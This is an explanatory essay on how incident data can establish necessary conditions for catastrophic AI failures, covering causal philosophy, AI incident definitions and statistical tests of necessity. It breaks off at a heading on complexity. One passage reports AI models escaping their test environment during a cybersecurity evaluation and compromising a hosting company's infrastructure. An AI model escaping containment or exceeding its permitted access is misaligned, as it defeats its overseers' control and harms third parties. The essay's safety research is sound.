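# Necessary conditions for catastrophic AI failures: what incident data can show

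## What a necessary condition is, and what counts as a catastrophic AI failure

A necessary condition is a factor without which an outcome of a given type never occurs. People who study accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) look for such factors because removing one would prevent the accident, whatever else goes wrong. They are most concerned about catastrophic failures, which would kill large numbers of people or do damage on a similar scale. Before they can use accident records to find necessary conditions, they have to define the outcome precisely and distinguish these conditions from the looser kinds of cause that accident reports name.

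In an invented accident, a town's waterworks uses an AI system to control how much chlorine a pump adds to the supply. One night a sensor fouls, the chlorine reading drops to nearly zero, and the system sets the pump to forty times the usual dose. The programmers never wrote a check to reject a dose that large. The supervisor who normally watches the readings has gone home sick, and by morning forty people are in hospital.

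Had the supervisor stayed, she would have seen the pump setting and shut the pump off. Her absence is a but-for cause, meaning a factor without which this particular event would not have occurred, though similar events might. The missing check is another. Neither is a necessary condition of chlorine overdoses from that pump, because an overdose could still occur with a supervisor at the screen who trusted the system, or with a check whose limit was set too high. It does seem necessary that the pump's tank holds enough chlorine to make people ill. If it never held that much, the pump could not poison the town, whatever happened to the sensor, the software or the staff.

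A sufficient condition is a factor, or a set of factors, whose presence always brings the outcome. No single factor in the story is sufficient (supervisors often go home sick and the water stays safe), but all of them together are. In symbols, $N$ is necessary for an outcome $O$ when $O \Rightarrow N$, meaning that without $N$ there is no $O$, and $S$ is sufficient when $S \Rightarrow O$. Claims of necessity and sufficiency apply to every event of a type, while a but-for claim applies to only one event.

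Regulators mostly use the but-for test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when companies must report harm under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It treats a malfunction as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. One of its examples is a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a physician to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. Reporting forms can be looser. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form that lets people mark an AI system as a "contributing factor", meaning that it played a supportive or secondary role, which leaves open whether the harm would have happened without it.

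### Mackie's house fire

The standard account of the factors named in accident reports comes from philosophy. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagined a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. Mackie argued that the experts mean the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions (short-circuit, flammable material, no sprinkler) that together were enough for a fire. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire with nothing flammable nearby or with a sprinkler in the right spot. It was not necessary for a fire either, because several other sets of conditions would have been enough, such as one that included an overturned oil stove.

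Mackie named such a factor an INUS condition, after the initials of a mouthful: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The word "necessary" in there is easy to misread. The short-circuit is necessary to its own set and not to house fires. Writing out all the sets makes this clearer:

$$P \Leftrightarrow (A \wedge B \wedge \neg C) \vee (D \wedge E \wedge F) \vee (G \wedge H \wedge I) \vee \dots$$

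Here $P$ is the fire, $A$ the short-circuit, $B$ the flammable material and $C$ the sprinkler. Each bracket is a route to the fire and a minimal sufficient condition for it, meaning that if any member is removed, the rest no longer suffice. Usually $A$ appears in some brackets and not in others. Mackie also allowed for a special case in which $A$ appears in every bracket, which makes it a necessary condition of the outcome. To find necessary conditions, we therefore look for factors that every route shares.

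A single investigation is poorly suited to finding a necessary condition. In Mackie's example of a house fire, the experts establish that a short-circuit happened, that the other conditions in its sufficient set were present, and that no other sufficient set was present that day. This shows which sufficient set caused this fire. The experts don't need to work out every other way a house can burn, so they rightly leave those out of their report.

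Accident reports also name many absences, such as a missing check, supervisor or sprinkler. This is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) credits John Stuart Mill with the view that a full cause combines factors that are present with factors that are absent. But the absence of a particular safeguard is rarely necessary for an accident, because the safeguard can be present and still fail. An investigator can reword the claim as "no effective safeguard", which makes it true of every accident, but only because a safeguard that did not stop the accident is ineffective by definition. The reworded claim therefore doesn't help anyone decide what to build.

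The but-for test has its own weakness, which philosophers call overdetermination. When two factors are each enough to bring about the outcome, removing either one alone changes nothing. Suppose the waterworks supervisor relies on an alarm instead of watching the screen, and on the night of the accident the supervisor is away and the alarm is broken. If the alarm had worked, nobody would have been there to hear it, and if the supervisor had been there, the alarm still wouldn't have sounded. Neither failure passes the test, though both plainly matter. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a summary of the opening of Mackie's later book, lists overdetermination among the problems he had to admit as soon as he proposed a but-for account of causation.

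His earlier paper gives a partial answer with an example from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets injured during a match. He does not bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The team loses, and would have won only if he had both batted and taken the catch. Correcting either lapse alone would not have changed the result, but preventing the injury would have. At the waterworks, the equivalent of the injury might be a budget cut that cancelled both the alarm repair and the relief supervisor. An investigator who tests the failures one at a time can miss the budget cut.

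### What removing a factor achieves

Removing a necessary condition for a failure blocks every route to it, including routes nobody has thought of. Suppose the waterworks replaces its large tank with one that holds a single day's normal dose. That pump could then no longer cause an overdose, whatever else went wrong. A relief supervisor would have blocked only the route taken that night. This difference matters when people are still discovering how a technology can fail.

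A factor can be present in every case without causing any of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cock crows before each sunrise. Silencing the cock would not delay the sun. Prevention requires a factor that is both necessary and a cause, and even perfect co-occurrence cannot establish that a factor is a cause.

A condition can also be important without being necessary. If nine in ten chlorine overdoses came from unchecked pump settings, adding a check would prevent most of them and might cost far less than a new tank. Some necessary conditions are so close to the system's purpose that removing them means giving up the system. For a frequent, minor harm, closing the most common route is probably the better use of money. Finding what all routes share matters more as the harm gets worse, because leaving even one route to a catastrophe open may be unacceptable.

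### Levels of harm

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The wording follows Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Their definition lists four kinds of harm, which may come about directly or indirectly:

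- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, or much greater harm, but did not. The waterworks would have had a near miss if the supervisor had shut off the pump in time. The OECD puts near misses under "AI hazards", a wider class of events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

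Other fields define "incident" differently. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but it becomes an "accident" if it burns them, as the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains. So an aviation incident can be what AI researchers would call a near miss. Definitions also vary within the AI field. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that most policy documents require harm to have happened, while some databases also accept events that only came close to causing harm.

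A serious incident involves death, grave injury, major disruption or comparable damage. The waterworks accident would count. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD definition is nearly the same.

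The legal meaning of "serious" sometimes differs from the ordinary one. A power cut that engineers fully reversed within a day would not qualify as an infrastructure disruption under the Act, however many homes lost power. A recruitment system that excludes applicants because of their ethnicity or gender can qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, as the European Commission notes, although it injures nobody and damages nothing.

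A catastrophic AI failure is one that causes mass deaths or damage on a comparable scale. The nearest OECD term is "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This is a lower bar because the effects can be local. A failure that overwhelmed one small town could be an AI disaster without being a catastrophe. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version dropped those thresholds.

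Few AI failures, and quite possibly none, have been catastrophic. The evidence that there have been none is indirect. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) quotes Nick Moës, who directs The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. He warned in December 2025 that it might be one of the last years in which people could still prevent an AI disaster as the OECD defines it, which implies that he knew of none so far. The article also describes the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and market prices fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. This is a borderline case, because prices regained most of the loss the same day and it is debatable whether the trading programs of 2010 count as AI.

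An incident from July 2026 is more typical of the record. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was much discussed, but it was far less severe than one that causes mass death. Almost everything researchers know about AI failures comes from near misses and from events at or somewhat above this level of severity.

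### How the outcome changes the answer

A claim about what "AI failures" require will tend to be either false or empty until somebody specifies which failures. Every fatal crash of a self-driving car requires a vehicle moving with enough force to kill and a person within its reach. An automated benefits system that sends people notices for debts they do not owe involves no vehicle, but it requires a record of the person, a rule that turns the record into a debt, and some means of demanding payment. Both events are AI incidents under the OECD definition. They have in common an AI system, somebody to harm, and a way for the system to cause that harm, but listing these does little more than restate the definition.

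The comparison group also affects which conditions stand out. Mackie pointed out that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. If we are comparing people who catch influenza with everyone else, the virus is part of the answer. If we are asking why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, it is part of the background. Similarly, the power to operate machinery may stand out as a condition of fatal failures when we compare all AI systems in use. It would not stand out among systems that run factories and vehicles, because all of them have it, whether or not they cause harm.

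Every catastrophic AI failure is also an AI incident, so anything necessary for all AI incidents is necessary for catastrophes too. But catastrophes may also have necessary conditions that smaller harms do not. Mass deaths plausibly require that a system's effects reach a great many people, while a misread scan can kill one patient without any such reach. That patient's death is not evidence against the claim about catastrophes, because the claim covers only mass deaths. Similarly, a factor that turns up in every fatal car crash may be necessary for crashes but irrelevant to an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid.

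## How data can support or refute a claim of necessity

To claim that a factor is necessary for a failure is to predict that nobody will ever find a failure without it. Suppose someone claims that an AI-run waterworks can have a chlorine overdose only if the AI system can set the dose without a person's approval, an arrangement we can call free control. An invented survey of 1,000 waterworks finds the following over one year:

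| | Free control | A person approves each dose |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 20 | 0 |
| No overdose | 588 | 392 |

The claim that free control is necessary for an overdose would be false if even one waterworks had an overdose while a person was approving the doses, perhaps because that person trusted the system and approved a bad dose. One true counterexample would refute the claim, however many overdoses fit it. The 588 waterworks with free control and no overdose do not count against the claim, because they show only that free control is not sufficient for an overdose.

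An empty cell does not prove necessity, though. The counterexample may not have happened yet, or someone may have misclassified it. Political scientists developed many of the methods for dealing with these problems, usually to study wars and revolutions. The examples below come from their work and from invented accidents, so they illustrate the tests but are not evidence about AI harm.

### Which cases count as evidence

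Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 paper, defended testing claims of necessity by studying only cases in which the outcome occurred. Statisticians often warn against this practice, known as selection on the outcome. To test whether social revolutions require a crisis of the state, Dion argued, a researcher should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis came before each one. A crisis without a revolution is irrelevant, because a necessary condition does not guarantee the outcome.

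Dion applied this to data on Latin America that Barbara Geddes had compiled to test Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions. Geddes used defeat in war or loss of territory as the sign of a crisis. Bolivia had a revolution within 20 years of a defeat, but five other defeats led to none, and the revolutions in Mexico (1910) and Nicaragua (1979) followed no defeat at all. The five defeats without a revolution count against sufficiency but have no bearing on necessity. Mexico and Nicaragua refute necessity, provided Geddes coded them correctly. Sekhon pointed out in *Quality Meets Quantity* that the same data support the weaker claim that foreign threats make revolution more likely.

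Researchers who study only failures can therefore still look for counterexamples to a claim of necessity. They can't test whether a condition is sufficient or work out how much it raises the risk, because both require cases without a failure. Choosing failures because they have the condition is worse. In Dion's example, a researcher who thinks revolutions need charismatic leaders, and finds revolutions by reading about such leaders, will tend to miss the counterexamples. An AI incident database could have the same flaw if people mainly report familiar kinds of fault.

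Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, disagreed with Dion and argued that every case in a carefully defined population is informative, including cases without the outcome. Seawright reanalysed two well-known studies to show that sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only those with the outcome. According to Seawright, earlier authors had dismissed cases without the outcome because they assumed that the outcome, or the condition, would be equally common whether or not the hypothesis was true.

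The waterworks survey shows how cases without a failure can be informative. An overdose at any of the 392 waterworks where a person approves each dose would have refuted the claim, and none occurred. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how many overdoses we would expect there if the claim were false. If the expected rate were 1 in 50 per waterworks per year, a year without any overdoses would be nearly impossible. If it were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 68% chance of no overdoses, so their absence tells us little. It would take 2,995 such waterworks to bring that chance below 5%.

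Clarke (2002), in *The Reverend and the Ravens*, connected the dispute to an old puzzle by the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to support the claim. The usual Bayesian answer is that the shoe does support it, but only very slightly, because so many things are not black. Clarke also objected that Seawright's method relies on an assumption that no Bayesian would make. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002) also wrote a rejoinder, *Watching Your Posterior*, which called Seawright's method a "fundamental critique" of their own.

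For rare failures, the dispute matters less than it seems because each safe case adds so little evidence. Researchers need safe cases anyway, to find out whether a condition is trivial. Seawright later, in *Beyond Mill*, called causal inference from qualitative comparisons of cases weak but still worth doing.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose that a share $q$ of all failures of some type lack the condition. If we draw $n$ of those failures at random, the chance that every one has the condition is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound on the share of failures lacking the condition:

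$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five failures the bound is 45%, so even if all five have the condition, nearly half of all such failures could still occur without it. For 20 failures the bound is 14%, and a bound of 1% requires 299. No clear catastrophic AI failure is on record, so $n$ is zero for catastrophes and there is no bound. The formula also assumes that the failures are a random sample of the type we care about, so 20 incidents with older AI systems may not give a bound for newer ones.

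Dion reached a much more encouraging answer, that five cases can be enough. The calculation uses Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses: that the condition is necessary, and a rival on which only a share $r$ of failures have it. If $p$ is the probability we gave to necessity beforehand, then after $n$ failures that all have the condition it becomes

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r^n}$$

Dion set both $p$ and $r$ to one half. The probability of necessity then rises to 67% after one case, 94% after four and 97% after five.

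The result depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. Five cases can make it unlikely that the condition turns up in only half of failures, but they are weak evidence against the hypothesis that it turns up in 90% of them. By the same formula, it takes 28 cases for the probability that the condition is necessary to pass 95% against the 90% rival, and 293 against a 99% rival. Anyone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe by removing one factor should worry about the 99% rival, because it means the catastrophe could still happen without that factor. According to Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, a 2000 paper by Braumoeller and Goertz would reject a claim of necessity with fewer than seven supporting cases, even if it had no counterexamples.

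### Conditions that are present nearly everywhere

Finding a feature in every recorded failure can also be weak evidence that the feature is necessary. If 95% of all AI systems have the feature, and it has nothing to do with failures, the probability that all 20 of 20 failures have it is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. If only 60% of systems have the feature, as with free control among the waterworks that had no overdose, the probability falls to about 1 in 27,000.

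A researcher can tell these situations apart only by knowing how common the feature is among comparable systems that did not fail, which a list of failures cannot show. The comparison group need not be large. Suppose that all 20 failed systems have the feature and that we check 20 systems that did not fail. If 12 of those have it, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 600 times. If 19 have it, the difference would arise by chance half the time, so finding the feature in all 20 failures is weak evidence that it is necessary.

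This comparison does not settle whether a factor is necessary, as Dion illustrates with three examples about presidential elections. A graduation ceremony comes before every election, but ceremonies also take place in years without an election, so the comparison correctly gives no reason to think that elections need them. It fails to identify oxygen as necessary, because oxygen is just as plentiful in other years. It also wrongly suggests that election-night television programmes are necessary, because they appear almost only on election nights, although an election could go ahead without them. Researchers therefore also need a reason why the outcome could not happen without the factor. Dion recommends studying cases that share the outcome and differ in as many other ways as possible, because they will have fewer features in common by accident.

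Oxygen and electricity are trivial necessary conditions: the claim is true, but nobody would remove them to prevent a failure.

### Coding errors

Everything so far assumes that the records are right, but coders have to mark the condition as present or absent based on incident reports that are often vague. Suppose they have a 5% chance of missing the condition when it is present. Then 20 failures that all truly have it will produce at least one false counterexample with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$, so a researcher who rejected the claim at the first apparent counterexample would reject a true claim nearly two times in three. Sekhon notes that, in general, random measurement error makes even an exceptionless relationship look probabilistic.

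Braumoeller and Goertz proposed estimating the error rate and rejecting the claim only if there are more counterexamples than error would explain. With 20 failures and a 5% error rate, error produces three or more false counterexamples about 7.5% of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the claim would therefore reject it only if there were at least four counterexamples.

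Hug tried their test on the claim that a strong welfare state requires a strong left-wing party. Among 16 countries, the only counterexample was Ireland, which had a strong welfare state without such a party. The test does not reject the claim if one country in 16 might be in the wrong category, as Hug assumed. But Hug estimated that with so few countries, the test would fail to reject a false claim almost 60% of the time.

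An analyst who tolerates three counterexamples among 20 failures could be ignoring how 15% of them happened. It is usually better to recheck the evidence for each apparent counterexample. The analyst should reread the confirming cases just as carefully, because coders can also mark an absent condition as present. A coder who knows that a system failed may be inclined to see weak oversight in the report. If two of 20 failures lack the condition, and coders wrongly mark it as present in half of such cases, they will miss both counterexamples one time in four.

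A second coder reduces the errors caused by missed conditions. If each coder independently misses 5% of conditions, and we treat a condition as absent only when both mark it absent, the chance of at least one false counterexample among 20 cases drops from 64% to about 5%. But this rule also makes real counterexamples easier to lose, since either coder can now remove one by wrongly marking the condition present.

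### Qualitative comparative analysis

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method that codes cases as members of sets and looks for conditions, or combinations of them, that go with an outcome. Membership can be all or nothing, or a score between 0 and 1 in what researchers call a fuzzy set. If $x$ is a case's score on the condition and $y$ its score on the outcome, researchers judge necessity by three measures, which *Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of an online guide to QCA software, sets out:

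$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum \min(x,y)}{\sum y} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\sum \min(x,y)}{\sum x}$$

$$\text{relevance of necessity} = \frac{\sum (1-x)}{\sum \big(1-\min(x,y)\big)}$$

With all-or-nothing codes, consistency is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. In the waterworks survey it is 20/20, or 1. Coverage is 20/608, or about 0.03, because most waterworks with free control had no overdose. Relevance is 392/980, or 0.4, and it would fall towards zero if nearly every waterworks had free control. When failures are rare, coverage will be tiny for any condition that is not also rare, so coverage is a poor sign of triviality and relevance is a better one.

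Fuzzy scores let researchers grade both the condition and the harm. Here are five invented waterworks, with $x$ for how freely the AI system could set the dose and $y$ for how severe the overdose was:

| Waterworks | $x$ | $y$ | $\min(x,y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

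Consistency is 2.2/2.3, or 0.96. It would be 1 if no waterworks had a harm score above its freedom score, but D does. Coverage is 2.2/3.6, or 0.61, and relevance is 1.4/2.8, or 0.5.

A high consistency score can be misleading because a condition and its opposite can both have one. *Analysis of necessity* gives a five-case example in which a condition has a consistency of 1 and its opposite has a consistency of 0.81. This can happen because a case with a middling membership score belongs partly to both sets. An analyst of AI incidents could therefore find that both "strong oversight" and "weak oversight" appear necessary.

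QCA is also sensitive to miscoding. Hug used QCA on the same 16 countries to find which combinations of conditions are sufficient for a strong welfare state, then changed the coded outcome of one country at a time and reran the analysis. The result changed in four of the 16 runs. When Hug changed the coded outcomes of two countries at a time, the result changed in more than 60% of runs.

### Necessary condition analysis

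Necessary condition analysis (NCA) measures how much of a condition is needed for a given level of an outcome. As Dul (2026) describes in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, the researcher plots each case with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If high levels of the outcome require high levels of the condition, the upper left corner of the plot will be empty. A ceiling line separates this empty zone from the rest of the plot.

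Suppose that waterworks have tanks holding anywhere from zero to ten days' normal dose of chlorine, and that overdoses injure between zero and 100 people. In the records, no overdose has injured more than 20 people for each day's dose in the tank. The ceiling line is then $y = 20x$, which reaches 100 people at five days. An overdose can injure 60 people only if the tank holds at least three days' dose. A bigger tank does not guarantee 60 injuries, because the line only sets the maximum number of injuries.

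The effect size is the area of the empty zone divided by the scope, meaning the whole area in which cases could lie:

$$d = \frac{\text{empty zone}}{\text{scope}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 100}{10 \times 100} = 0.25$$

An effect size of zero means that the corner has no empty space and the condition does not limit the outcome.

This helps an engineer who can make the tank smaller but cannot do without one. According to *Data analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to NCA, a condition may be trivial when most cases already have more of it than the highest outcome requires. That could still be true here, if most waterworks have tanks that hold more than five days' dose. A small sample can also leave the corner empty by chance, especially if it contains only two or three severe overdoses and these happened to involve large tanks. The line extends only as far as the worst harm on record,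 so plotting accidents that injured up to 100 people does not show what it would take to injure 10,000.

### Allowing exceptions

Researchers have to decide whether a necessary condition may have exceptions. The definition used so far allows none. Dul also accepts "typical" necessity, under which the outcome almost never occurs without the condition. A rare exception may then stay in the data as a special case worth studying, although Dul gives no numerical threshold for "rare". If there are many exceptions that error does not explain, Dul would reject the claim instead of relaxing it.

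Dion prefers to work as if exceptions were impossible, because researchers then have to explain each apparent one. Dion's example comes from the historian Robert Fogel. Economic arguments against slavery gained support in the United States between 1843 and 1857, when the economy was apparently booming. This seems to contradict the claim that such arguments succeed only in bad times, but Fogel found that the general prosperity hid a depression among northern workers. A researcher content with typical necessity might have dismissed the period as an exception without investigating it.

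Allowing exceptions also requires more data. Suppose "necessary" means present in 95% of failures, and the rival hypothesis is that the condition is present in 90%. To reach 95% confidence, Dion's method then requires 55 consecutive cases with the condition present, instead of the 28 required when no exceptions are allowed. A condition present in 95% of cases may be a good enough target for minor AI incidents, but not for catastrophes, because any exception would be a catastrophe.

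### The probability of necessity

An investigator of one accident wants to know whether a factor was a but-for cause of that accident. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a measure for this, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur:

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = 0 \mid X = 1,\ Y = 1)$$

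Here $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome that would have followed if the factor had been absent. Nobody can observe this for an accident that has already happened, so we have to estimate it from other cases. Jin Tian and Pearl worked out the tightest limits that the data allow:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{P(y) - P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}\right) \le PN \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{P(y'_{x'}) - P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right)$$

In this formula, $P(y)$ is the overall probability of failure, $P(x,y)$ is the probability that the factor and the failure both occur, and $P(x',y')$ is the probability that neither occurs. $P(y_{x'})$, which an experiment can measure, is the probability of failure if the factor were removed from every system, and $P(y'_{x'})$ is the probability of no failure in that case.

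The lower limit becomes much simpler if there is no confounding, meaning that systems with and without the factor are otherwise equally prone to failure:

$$PN \ge 1 - \frac{P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the risk of an overdose is 4 in 1,000 a year for pumps with no automatic check on the dose, and 1 in 1,000 for pumps with a check. The lower limit is then $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. Among 100,000 unchecked pumps, we expect 400 overdoses a year. If the same pumps had checks, we would expect 100. So at most 100 of the 400 would have happened anyway, and the missing check was a but-for cause of at least 300, or 75%.

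The true probability could be higher than 0.75, because the check might have caused some of the 100 overdoses, for instance by freezing the pump at a bad setting. If the check never causes an overdose, the probability is exactly 0.75. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) describes it as conventional for yes-or-no outcomes.

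So if an unchecked pump overdoses, the missing check was probably a but-for cause, which would be enough under the European Commission's reporting standard. But a missing check is not a necessary condition of overdoses, because 100 in every 100,000 checked pumps also overdose, and each of those is a counterexample. If a factor is necessary, the risk without it is zero and the lower limit is 1.

The 0.75 also holds only if there is no confounding. Waterworks without a check might tend to be old and have bad sensors, and might have had 3 overdoses per 1,000 pumps even with a check. The lower limit would then drop to 0.25. Calculating any of these figures requires a denominator for systems with the factor and another for systems without it. The denominator is the number of occasions on which a failure could have occurred.

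### Redundant causes

In the waterworks example, neither the broken alarm nor the absent supervisor passed the but-for test. The same problem affects experiments and statistics. Suppose two AI systems, one managing water quality and one managing maintenance, both order the pump to release forty times the usual dose on the same night. Either order alone would have been enough, so the probability of necessity is zero for each.

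If either of two orders was enough to cause an overdose, an experimenter who repeated the events and removed one order at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would prevent the overdose. Finding such combinations takes a lot of work, because ten suspected factors make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

The legal "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test, which Dul attributes to Wright, handles this better. It is close to Mackie's account of the house fire. Under this test, the water-quality order counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that was enough for the overdose but would not have been enough without it. The water-quality order, the full tank and the missing check form such a set. Replacing the water-quality order with the maintenance order gives another, so both orders count as causes.

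Neither order is necessary for an overdose, but both routes to one require that some AI system can order the pump to release too much chlorine. A limit built into the pump would block both routes. To find this shared condition, the investigator has to describe the cause more broadly than "the water-quality system sent an order".

### Widening a condition

Describing a condition more broadly can reveal what the failures share. *Theory*, another chapter on NCA, gives the example of apple pie, which requires apples but not green ones, because red apples will do. But anyone can also rescue a failed claim this way. If a failure turns up without $X$ but with $Z$, the researcher can say that "$X$ or $Z$" is necessary, and add another alternative when the next counterexample arrives. *Analysis of necessity* explains that this always succeeds in the end, because each alternative enlarges the set of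 cases that meet the condition, until it includes practically every case with the outcome.

Suppose that 60% of ordinary systems have each feature, independently of the others, and that none of the features is related to failures.

| Condition | Share of ordinary systems that meet it | Chance that 20 of 20 failures meet it |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 60% | 0.004% |
| Either of two | 84% | 3% |
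| Any of three | 94% | 27% |
| Any of five | 99% | 81% |

With five alternatives, a perfect record is what we should expect from features that do not matter.

Software can produce these conditions automatically. *Analysis of necessity* searches data on which democracies survived the period between the world wars, using five conditions and a minimum consistency of 0.9. The search returns ten results, seven of which are "or" statements. One of them is that a surviving democracy was either industrialised or not urbanised. Its consistency is 0.99, but its relevance is only 0.16, and it has no obvious use. When the search also requires a relevance of at least 0.6, only three results remain.

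A vague word can have the same effect as a long list of alternatives. Dion warns that a claim about "domestic crises" will not persuade sceptics if the standard for a crisis can be loosened without limit. "Poor control" is a common example in accident research. If an investigator takes the accident itself as proof that control was poor, no accident can be a counterexample, just as none can refute the claim about "no effective safeguard".

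Researchers can also protect a claim by narrowing the cases it covers. *Theory* uses the claim that a person must understand English to read a certain book. Someone who reads it in translation is a counterexample, so *Theory* limits the claim to the original edition. This is reasonable because the limit follows from how reading works and anyone can check which edition a reader has. Limiting a claim about AI failures to "normal conditions" after a counterexample would be less reasonable if there were no independent way to tell which conditions are normal.

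The safest course is to fix the definition before looking at the cases and have coders apply it without knowing which systems failed. If a counterexample leads the researcher to broaden the definition, they should test it on new cases and check how many safe systems also meet it. For example, the definition might count control as "poor" unless a person reviews every dose, sees the sensor readings, and has the time and authority to stop the pump. If an overdose happens when all of these conditions are met, poor control is not necessary for an overdose.

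## Conditions proposed by accident theory and by studies of past disasters

Researchers proposed conditions for disasters long before anyone kept records of AI incidents. They drew on accidents in nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and aviation, hardly any of which involved AI. Most were serious incidents, and a few, such as the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, were catastrophes. People who study AI failures have since borrowed several of these theories, often without asking whether a theory describes conditions necessary for every disaster or only conditions that make one more likely.

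### Warnings that nobody acted on

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in the 1970s that "failures of foresight" come before large disasters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that he found people routinely overlooked early warnings because of their beliefs about hazards and how to avoid them. The warnings build up over a long period that later researchers call incubation.

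Turner was describing a common precursor, and he did not think that heeding warnings would prevent every disaster. *Barry Turner*, an article about him, quotes his view that people can reduce uncertainty only so far and that even successful precautions depend partly on luck. If we read his theory as a claim of necessity, a disaster that gave no sign beforehand would refute it. Such a disaster is hard to identify, because investigators who search the files afterwards can nearly always find a memo that looks like a warning. To learn whether such memos are unusual, they would have to read the files of similar organisations that had no disaster.

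Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and explained why people stop heeding warnings. She described a "normalization of deviance," in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the practice as normal. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The managers who approved the Challenger launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe.

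Vaughan's theory explains how one disaster came about. It better supports the claim that the process she describes raises the risk of disaster than the claim that the process is necessary. A disaster would disprove the second claim if staff had kept to their safety norms, or if it followed their first breach of those norms. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This shows that the process is widespread, but not that it is necessary for a disaster.

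### Gaps that line up

The psychologist James Reason wrote in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) that disasters arise from several factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". His examples of local triggers show that he meant necessary to a particular disaster, so these factors are but-for causes. The examples include an unusually cold night before the Challenger launch, an electrical test at Chernobyl, and a high tide at Zeebrugge, where the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour with its bow doors open. Each may have been a but-for cause of its own disaster, but none played a part in the other two.

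Reason was more interested in latent failures, meaning bad decisions about design, staffing or maintenance that do no harm until something triggers them. He argued that the more latent failures a system contains, the more likely an accident becomes. For evidence he used 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which were far less serious than disasters. Analysts had identified 387 root causes. At least 92% were man-made, but plant operators had initiated only about 8%. Most began with maintenance or with managers' decisions.

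In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each layer of defence is a slice with holes that move, open and close. A disaster "requires a lining up of the holes" (Reason, 1998, *Achieving a safe culture*). This condition is necessary, but nearly true by definition, because harm that got past every defence must have found a gap in each. Reason also limited the claim to well-defended systems such as nuclear plants and airliners. In mining, by contrast, an accident can kill someone when there are hardly any defences to get through.

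Reason wrote in 1990 that his idea would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight, and he called for indicators that would predict accidents across many kinds of system. He cited one study with a comparison group, which matched safe companies with unsafe ones on other variables. The study found that top managers' concern with safety distinguished the two groups best, followed by a good safety information system. This finding is evidence about risk, so a disaster at a company with concerned managers would not contradict it.

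### Complexity and tight coupling

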